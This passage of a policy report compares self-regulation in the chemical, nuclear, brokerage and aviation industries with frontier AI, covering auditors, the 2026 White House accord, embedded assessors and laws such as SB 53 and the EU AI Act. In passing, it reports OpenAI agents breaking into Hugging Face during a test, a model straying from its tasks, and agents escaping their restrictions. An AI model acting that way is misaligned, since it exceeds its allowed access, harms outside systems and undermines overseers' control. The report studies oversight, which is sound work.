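Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to how much the company gained from each goal. Fewer accidents lower insurance and liability costs, workers want to avoid injury, and much of the improvement takes management attention rather than new equipment. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and because some of the chemicals were unregulated, a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them. If the same holds for AI, voluntary measures should work better against failures that annoy paying customers than against harm to people who aren't customers. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern. The company shelved a model that strayed from its tasks but waited weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

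From 2005, the chemical association required its members to be certified by an independent body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. The certifiers assessed companies' management systems but set no limit on their emissions, which may be why certification changed so little.

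Responsible Care did help the industry in other ways. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) found that members received fewer planned government inspections, although their overall chance of an inspection did not fall. A scheme can therefore reassure investors and officials even if it has not reduced pollution.

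### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within six months, industry leaders had set up an institute to raise safety standards at every US nuclear plant, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). Wallace, a former nuclear executive, lists the institute's four main activities as evaluating plants, training staff, analysing events and helping plants that need it.

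The institute's inspectors visit plants whether or not they are in trouble. It was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months when a presidential commission examined it after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill (Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*). Once a year, the companies' chief executives attend a closed session where the institute ranks them from best to worst (Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*).

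Operators also have money at stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, all of them must contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney, who is scathing about the official regulator and gives the institute most of the credit for safety, calls this a "suicide pact" and writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. To illustrate the effect of shared liability, suppose 26 operators each have a 2% chance per year of an accident that would cost each of the others $100 million. Each operator then expects to lose $50 million a year from the others' accidents (25 × 0.02 × $100 million). An inspection scheme that halved the risk would save each an expected $25 million a year, so they would have good reason to pay for inspectors and to want them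 to be strict.

The official regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a reactor. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown. They call this arrangement the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from the political scientist Joseph Rees.

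*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of the institute, presents it as a surprising success. Plant safety improved greatly, but the cause is hard to isolate. The NRC tightened its own requirements after the accident, and every operator joined the institute at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this lack of a comparison group is a general difficulty for schemes in concentrated industries.

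It also helped that the nuclear power industry consisted of few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them, as King and Lenox point out. A utility that shut down a reactor for repairs did not usually lose its customers to a less careful rival. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and release new models every few months.

### Brokers and FINRA

A US brokerage that deals with the public must normally belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members. This arrangement dates from the Maloney Act of 1938, which let brokers police themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

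FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC has to approve most new rules and can change existing ones. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The law makes membership compulsory, so a brokerage cannot escape a penalty by resigning and continuing to operate as before. FINRA is therefore an example of co-regulation rather than a voluntary measure.

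Its predecessor's failure showed why the supervision matters. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used published price data to examine 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC investigated, and in 1996 it censured the brokers' association for failing to police its own members and required it to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

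FINRA's record since then is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru found that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. They could count them only because FINRA runs a public register in which brokers must disclose misconduct. Like the nuclear institute, FINRA covers nearly the whole industry, so nobody knows how brokers would behave without it.

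### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for aircraft, and the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises staff at companies such as Boeing to approve some of the work on its behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

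An investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, found that in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. About 45 FAA staff supervised some 1,500 such employees.

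An expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including its delegation of work to company employees, was effective and had contributed to aviation's excellent safety record. Congress kept the system, but that December it passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees and forbidding companies to interfere with their work. The FAA had always had the power to refuse certification, but it did not know enough about MCAS to use it.

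### What separates the successes from the failures

The cases differ in several respects at once.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | FINRA | Boeing and the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Activities, with no required results | Operating standards and a ranking of plants | Detailed rules that the SEC approves | Legal safety requirements |
| Who checks | The company itself | The institute, with the NRC behind it | FINRA, with the SEC behind it | Largely Boeing employees under FAA supervision |
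| Penalty | Expulsion, which the association had never used | Low ranking, trouble with insurance, closure by the NRC | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Refusal or loss of certification |
| Shared losses | Reputation | Reputation and liability | Partly, through a fund for customers of failed brokerages | Few |
| Result | No faster fall in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents | Large improvement, partly due to other causes | Regular enforcement with serious lapses | Long record of safety, then two fatal crashes |

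Shared losses explain why companies start self-regulation schemes but not why the schemes succeed. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that the codes appeared in industries that the public or the government saw as untrustworthy or unsafe. After Bhopal, chemical companies had as much reason as anyone to fear one another's accidents. But King and Lenox observe that an industry can protect its reputation by improving its image. A nuclear operator that has to help pay for a meltdown, by contrast, avoids that loss only if the meltdown doesn't happen.

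A self-regulation scheme without penalties may attract careless companies and put off careful ones. Suppose joining costs $1 million a year and lowers a company's expected losses from lawsuits and bad publicity by 10%. A careful company that expects to lose $5 million would save $500,000 and stay out, while a careless one that expects to lose $40 million would save $4 million and join. If the scheme also required members to improve their practices, at a net cost of $6 million to the careless company, that company would no longer join just for protection. Lenox and Nash compared schemes run by four trade associations in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), and their results suggest that a scheme needs a credible threat of expulsion to keep weak performers from joining just to protect themselves.

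Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies do what they have promised. They studied US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to find and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. Steady inspection may therefore do more good than threatening companies into hurried promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

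*The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020), a wider review, similarly found that mandatory rules usually improve companies' environmental performance a good deal, while voluntary schemes alone seldom do. More than 300,000 companies had adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, but most studies found that certified sites polluted about as much as uncertified ones, or more. Organisers have little reason to expel poor performers because a scheme's survival often depends on its size.

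The few studies that looked at combining voluntary and mandatory measures found that the combination worked well. Aragón-Correa and colleagues also note that enforcement lapses and corporate lobbying can weaken mandatory rules. Their evidence comes from environmental policy, so it applies only indirectly to AI, but it covers many schemes and industries.

People who recommend self-regulation for dangerous industries also tend to want a public authority to back it. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to police itself as a "supplement to government oversight". Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who found the largest benefit from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, call self-regulation a complement to regulation. In 1994, Cunningham argued in *Policing Pollution* that the scheme needed oversight from outside the industry.

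### How frontier AI compares

*Measurable standards.* AI developers' safety frameworks look much like the Responsible Care codes. SaferAI found that the frameworks describe procedures fairly well but do not state a risk tolerance that an outsider could properly check. A developer can follow such a framework faithfully without achieving any particular level of safety.

Outsiders have examined some AI developers closely, but only at the developers' invitation and on their terms. OpenAI, for example, chose which week of the Hugging Face incident METR and Redwood Research would study, whereas a nuclear operator does not choose the period its inspectors ask about. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) discusses a White House executive order under which some developers may give the government limited access to models before release. It argues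 that officials can learn from such a review without anyone holding the developer to a standard. BBB National Programs runs self-regulatory schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in the subject.

Frontier AI developers face almost no threat of expulsion or penalties for breaking voluntary commitments. A developer that ignored the September accord would not lose a licence or its insurance, and no body can bar it from the market as FINRA can bar a broker. An industry association could not easily impose penalties either, because antitrust law often restricts competitors from punishing one another, as King and Lenox note. Without a penalty, developers have the same incentives as in the two-developer game, where each company does better by racing.

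AI developers share only some of the losses when one of them causes harm. A catastrophe caused by one developer would probably bring public anger and strict laws down on all of them, as Bhopal and Three Mile Island did in their industries. But AI developers do not insure one another. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no other developer had to pay, and some may have gained customers. A law that made developers share liability would give them a stronger reason to inspect one another, but it would also make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones.

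*A credible threat of law.* Aragón-Correa and colleagues report that managers do more for the environment when they expect stricter rules. AI developers already face binding duties in the EU and California, so they have reason to take the possibility of more seriously. The US government can also act abruptly. BBB National Programs reports that on June 12, 2026, the government used export controls in response to worries about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models. Unlike the NRC's power to close a reactor, this kind of intervention isn't tied to any standard that a company could follow to avoid it. If a government accepts voluntary measures instead of law, it weakens the threat that helps make them work.

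Frontier AI clearly meets only one of the five conditions, the threat of law, and that threat is stronger in some places than in others. An industry could create most of the other four within a few years if it wanted to. The nuclear operators set up their institute in months, and some people have proposed a body like FINRA for AI.

### Hazards that nobody can yet measure

The first condition would be the hardest to meet, because older industries can measure their hazards much better than AI developers can. Chemical companies can weigh what they release. Nuclear operators count emergency shutdowns and record workers' radiation doses. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of individual parts. AI models have no such parts. Even when Anthropic set a numerical threshold for AI research,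 METR's estimates fell on both sides of it.

Even in aviation, the accuracy of a risk calculation depends on its assumptions about behaviour. In its safety assessment of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds, less than half the time its own test pilot had taken. An assessment of a general-purpose model consists almost entirely of assumptions about how the model and its users will behave.

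AI also changes faster than nuclear reactors do. A reactor changes little between inspections, so a visit every 24 months is enough to show whether its operators have improved. An inspector who visited AI developers on that schedule would miss most of their models.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimate was imprecise even with 304 accidents over 23,780 plant-years. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot calculate a rate, but smaller failures, such as agents escaping their restrictions, are common enough to count. If every developer reported these failures in the same way, researchers could test whether developers that join a voluntary scheme improve faster than those that do not. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They were able to show that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution because the law required both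 members and non-members to report what they released.

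## Can outside auditors make voluntary measures credible without a law?

Frontier developers have started opening their work to outside scrutiny without being legally required to. In the autumn of 2026, six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave research groups unusually close access to their internal work. If these outsiders can get truthful information and check it, voluntary measures will do two of regulation's six jobs without a law.

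### Compliance, adequacy and safety

A developer can ask an auditor whether it followed its own safety framework, whether the framework is good enough, or whether a particular model is safe. A favorable answer to one of these questions provides little evidence about the others, though people often confuse them.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards if more than 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help. The auditor reads the test records, finds that 15% succeeded, and correctly reports that the company followed its policy. The report would be correct even if 20% were a poor limit, or if the model were dangerous in a way the framework leaves out, such as being able to attack a hospital's computers.

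| Question | What the auditor compares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its policy? | What staff did and what the policy requires | Vague wording and missing records |
| Is the policy adequate? | The policy and the known dangers | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Is the model safe? | The model's likely behaviour in use and the harm people will accept | Immature methods of measurement |

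Financial auditors give an opinion only on whether a company's accounts are fair, and investors know that this is not advice to buy the shares. Readers of AI audits don't yet make a similar distinction. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The warning is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may perform them.

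*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), released in June by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would require an audit to cover both the developer's compliance and the adequacy of its framework.

An auditor can answer the compliance question now if the policy is precise. Cotra's objection that it is premature to speak of "verifying" safety claims applies much more to the other two questions.

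### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs access to the evidence, including records from before anything went wrong. It also needs two kinds of expertise that few people combine. As Desai explains, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to test a company's controls and the evidence for them. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the certification company AIUC recently announced a joint service that combines the accountants' standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

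An auditor needs a clear standard. If a policy promises "appropriate" safeguards, two competent auditors can examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. If the auditor cannot publish its findings, outsiders must rely on the company's account of them.

Money is the hardest problem, because the company being judged usually chooses the judge and pays the bill. Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client, and *p* the chance that a critical report will lose that client. Let *L* be the cost to the auditor if people discover that it softened a report, and *q* the chance that they do. Softening the report pays if

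*pV* > *qL*.

Suppose the client is worth $5 million to the auditor, a critical report has a 40% chance of losing the client, and being exposed for leniency would cost the auditor $30 million. The auditor expects to lose $2 million by being critical. If the chance of exposure is 10%, it expects to lose $3 million by being lenient, so it does better by being honest. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss from leniency falls to $1.5 million, which makes leniency more profitable.

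In finance, false accounts are often discovered when the company runs out of cash. An AI auditor's mistake may stay hidden much longer, because a dangerous model can go for years without causing visible harm and the developer holds most of the records. Reputation therefore does less to keep AI auditors honest than it does for financial auditors.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the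 plants then cut their emissions. The experiment combined several changes, so it does not show how much each contributed. The plants also had to meet a legal limit, and a regulator read the reports, so a voluntary scheme might make audits more honest without reducing harm.

### The White House accord

The agreement that the six companies signed on September 29, 2026 is titled White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the White House called it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. More than 30 people attended, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) points out that Amazon did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

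The text runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into other people's systems in unintended ways;
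2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

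A board committee of outside directors gives staff somewhere to take warnings that managers dismiss. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's worries about security months before the Hugging Face attack.

The accord has no penalties and no stated way to hold a company liable for a breach. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked in an interview that New Vision carried. Barbry added that companies cannot simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing. General law on deception might apply to a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. But the signatories left "independent" undefined, so a company could hire an auditor biased in its favor without making a false announcement.

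### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
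| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan's article, published on December 6, is the most recent account. The commitments remain voluntary, and no date obliges the auditors to finish.

The deadlines are in an awkward order. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, so the auditor will have to agree to a job that nobody has yet defined. The auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but if it helped write them, it would later be checking its own work. The board committees are to meet by the day the standards are due, so they could easily review compliance before any auditor has reported and when the standards are only days old.

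According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House statement refers to "minimum internal standards", which each company could write for itself. The companies may still develop a shared standard through their regular meetings.

### Cato's welcome and Brookings's criticism

The qualified welcome mentioned earlier came from Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

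The text partly supports Londoño. In 2023, companies promised to let outsiders attack their models, but they did not promise to let outsiders examine their internal controls. The 2026 signatories agreed to that examination and to a reporting line to independent directors. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025 did not mention internal audit, so a company that did all four things would be better run than most developers were a year earlier.

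Wheeler's criticism is still right about the points that determine how strict an audit is. The signatories specified the number of layers and some of the subjects, and a company that hired no auditor would plainly break its commitment. But they did not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how to handle conflicts of interest or how much the auditor may see. Desai concludes that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour.

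The external auditor's task is also narrow. Auditors mostly check compliance, so they can find that controls are "working" even if those controls target the wrong dangers. The findings go to the board committee, and the four commitments don't include publishing them. If only the directors read an audit, it may improve the company, but it can't make the company more credible to anyone else.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

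Two signatories had already gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei had proposed this for the whole industry in September, so that outsiders could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments".

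OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access like an employee's for six people | A scope agreed with each assessor | Whether the internal controls work |
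| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently | None stated |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays | No terms stated |
| Who can end it | No law requires Anthropic to continue | No law requires OpenAI to continue | The company, which hires the auditor |

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. An outsider who can look around like an employee may find problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. OpenAI's assessors each have an agreed scope, which makes such problems harder to find, although four teams with different specialities may notice more than a single team would. A scope can leave out a great deal, as it did in the outside review of the Hugging Face attack.

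Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom American bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but lack the examiners' legal power. A bank cannot send its examiners away or refuse them records, and lying to them is a crime.

The right to redact may also matter more than the right to veto. In its acceleration study, METR could state its conclusion freely, but Anthropic's redactions left readers to take much of the reasoning on trust. A delay can also make a report less useful. If OpenAI asks for two months, the report may appear after customers have moved on to another model.

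None of these groups is completely independent. Even an assessor that accepts no fee needs access from the developer, and can lose it by displeasing the developer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, so OpenAI's closest rival owns part of a company that assesses OpenAI. Goodfire therefore has little reason to flatter OpenAI, but OpenAI may want to be careful about what it lets Goodfire see. Desai proposes that assessors disclose such relationships before they start and submit their own work to independent review.

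There are also too few assessors. If all six signatories wanted separate answers about compliance, adequacy and safety, and each answer took 11 weeks, as METR's acceleration study did, one team would need 198 weeks, or nearly four years. New audit firms could meet the demand, but most of the people best qualified to staff them work for the developers.

### Testing by governments

A government agency does not depend on a developer's fees, and it may have classified knowledge of weapons that no private auditor can use. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design by August 1 a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Developers can offer a model for a 30-day review, but the order gives the government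 no power to approve or block the launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

Officials finished the framework on time. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they planned to brief Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, but would not say whether they would publish it. If they do not, a company that missed the briefing could have to decide whether to join the framework without having seen it.

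Even participating developers may learn little, because the assessment is classified and the government shares the results with them only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for a response and no clear standard for deciding which models are covered, which makes it hard for a developer to dispute the decision.

There is a good case for some of this secrecy. From a published test for bioweapon knowledge, attackers would learn what to look for and developers would learn what to train on. But officials could keep the test secret and publish the rule that triggers it. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* compares this with export controls on computer hardware, where companies can check a chip's speed against a public limit. Congress could also draw on the framework, and a coalition asked the administration in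 September to release it for that reason (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The reviews may be less voluntary than the order implies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that in the same month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. Developers deciding whether to submit their next model will remember that, and fear of similar treatment can make them cooperate without a statute. It can also make them wary of showing officials bad results, especially when another government department has labelled one of their rivals a supply chain risk.

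Republican Senator Josh Hawley supported the June order but said in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) that reporting and monitoring should be mandatory. In September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory tests and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

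The White House is still relying on persuasion. Its task force held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force plans a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures, and that it discussed no new rules. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but did not say how they would respond to it.

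### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed instead that a US-led standards body test advanced models before their developers release them. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. By September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the idea, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

Such a body could fix several problems that individual audits leave unsolved. It could write one standard for everyone, so that two favourable reports would mean the same thing. It could also collect fees from all its members and assign the testers itself, as in Gujarat, so that no tester would lose income for criticising a company. It could afford specialists and equipment that a small nonprofit cannot.

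But developers would presumably fund the body and might govern it, and they share an interest in a standard they can all pass. Elon Musk of xAI has proposed that rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, test one another's models. He described this at the signing of the accord as "grading each other's homework". Rivals have the expertise and plenty of motive to find faults, but they could also learn each other's secrets, exaggerate a competitor's failings to delay its launch, or quietly agree to be lenient with one another.

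A voluntary copy of FINRA would lack the compulsory membership that gives FINRA's penalties their force. A developer that failed an audit could resign and release its model anyway, and would be most tempted to do so when it was far ahead of its competitors. The body might still deter this if large customers or insurers refused to deal with non-members, but there is little sign so far that they would.

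### Auditors without legal powers

Outside reviewers have already achieved a good deal at companies' invitation, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. An auditor's report can also help an honest company prove that it is careful, which it cannot do just by saying so.

An auditor with no legal authority can still create legal risk for a company's directors by warning them in writing. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious danger. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware court allowed such a case against Boeing's directors to proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million in 2021. If an AI auditor tells a board committee in writing that a control has failed, the directors can no longer say that they did not know. However, these suits compensate the company for its losses and don't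 compensate outsiders, such as someone whose computer an AI agent has attacked.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes standards of measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Companies can supply the first two voluntarily and promise the third, but an auditor cannot make them keep that promise. An auditor also cannot demand records from a developer that never hired one, and no company that stayed out of the accord has done so.

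Suppose an auditor had been working at OpenAI on June 27, 2026, when staff followed a security alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue. Under the accord, the auditor could have bypassed the managers and taken the matter to the board committee. The directors might have stopped the test, and the agents might never have reached Hugging Face. But if the directors had agreed with the managers, the auditor could only have objected, and the test would have continued.

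## What can regulation do that voluntary measures cannot?

A law could have let an official act on that auditor's objection by ordering OpenAI to stop the test. Most laws that now apply to frontier developers are more modest. They require the safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports that companies first produced voluntarily, and make it illegal to lie in them.

### California's SB 53

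Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A California Senate press release said the bill codified AI developers' voluntary commitments so that all the developers would compete on equal terms.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

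- publish a safety framework on ten subjects, among them its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally, and comply with it;
- publish a report on each new model by the day of release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses;
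- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish those the law protects for reporting serious dangers.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

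When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, it broke a voluntary commitment but no law. The same omission by a large developer would now be illegal. A developer may still drop a threshold from its framework, but it must now publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind explained the edits it made to its framework in 2025.

The summaries on internal use may be the most valuable part, since Anthropic considers its own use of its models riskier than its customers' use. The public won't see them, because the law exempts them from California's rules on public records.

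SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk or let the state block a release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill prescribes no particular standards.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the terms Hochul's office announced, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois has since passed a law on the same subjects, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states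 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, a developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk.

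The Code of Practice explains how to do this. A signatory can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show this another way. The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
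|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

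The Commission could use these powers only from August 2, 2026, two months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its safety index. The F that the institute gave Mistral, the only EU company on the list, therefore reflects how the law worked before anyone could enforce it with fines. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

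### How a company's own framework becomes enforceable

SB 53 makes a company's framework binding by requiring the company to publish it and "comply with" it. The company decides what to promise, and the attorney general can sue if it breaks a published promise. Because the company writes its own rules, legislators don't need to know which safeguards work, and the company can't object that the rules are impractical.

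The law's weakness is that it treats a careful company more harshly than a vague one. Suppose developer A promises "appropriate" safeguards before it releases a model that could help with a biological weapon. Developer B promises not to release such a model until outside testers have spent 1,000 hours trying and failing to get past its safeguards. If B releases its model after 900 hours of testing and A releases a similar one after 50, B has broken the law but A probably has not.

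B's lawyers will see a risk in making specific promises. The fine for breaking one is small, but a proven violation would also help customers and shareholders sue. B could avoid the risk by publishing a vaguer framework with a justification, and SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be good. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Breaking that promise could have been illegal under the new law, but the company gave other reasons for dropping it, and there is no evidence that SB 53 influenced the decision.

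The EU avoids much of this problem because the Act, rather than the developer's framework, imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk. A vague framework would not protect developer A if the Commission judged the developer's safeguards inadequate. But EU officials then have to decide which safeguards are adequate, which officials enforcing SB 53 do not have to do.

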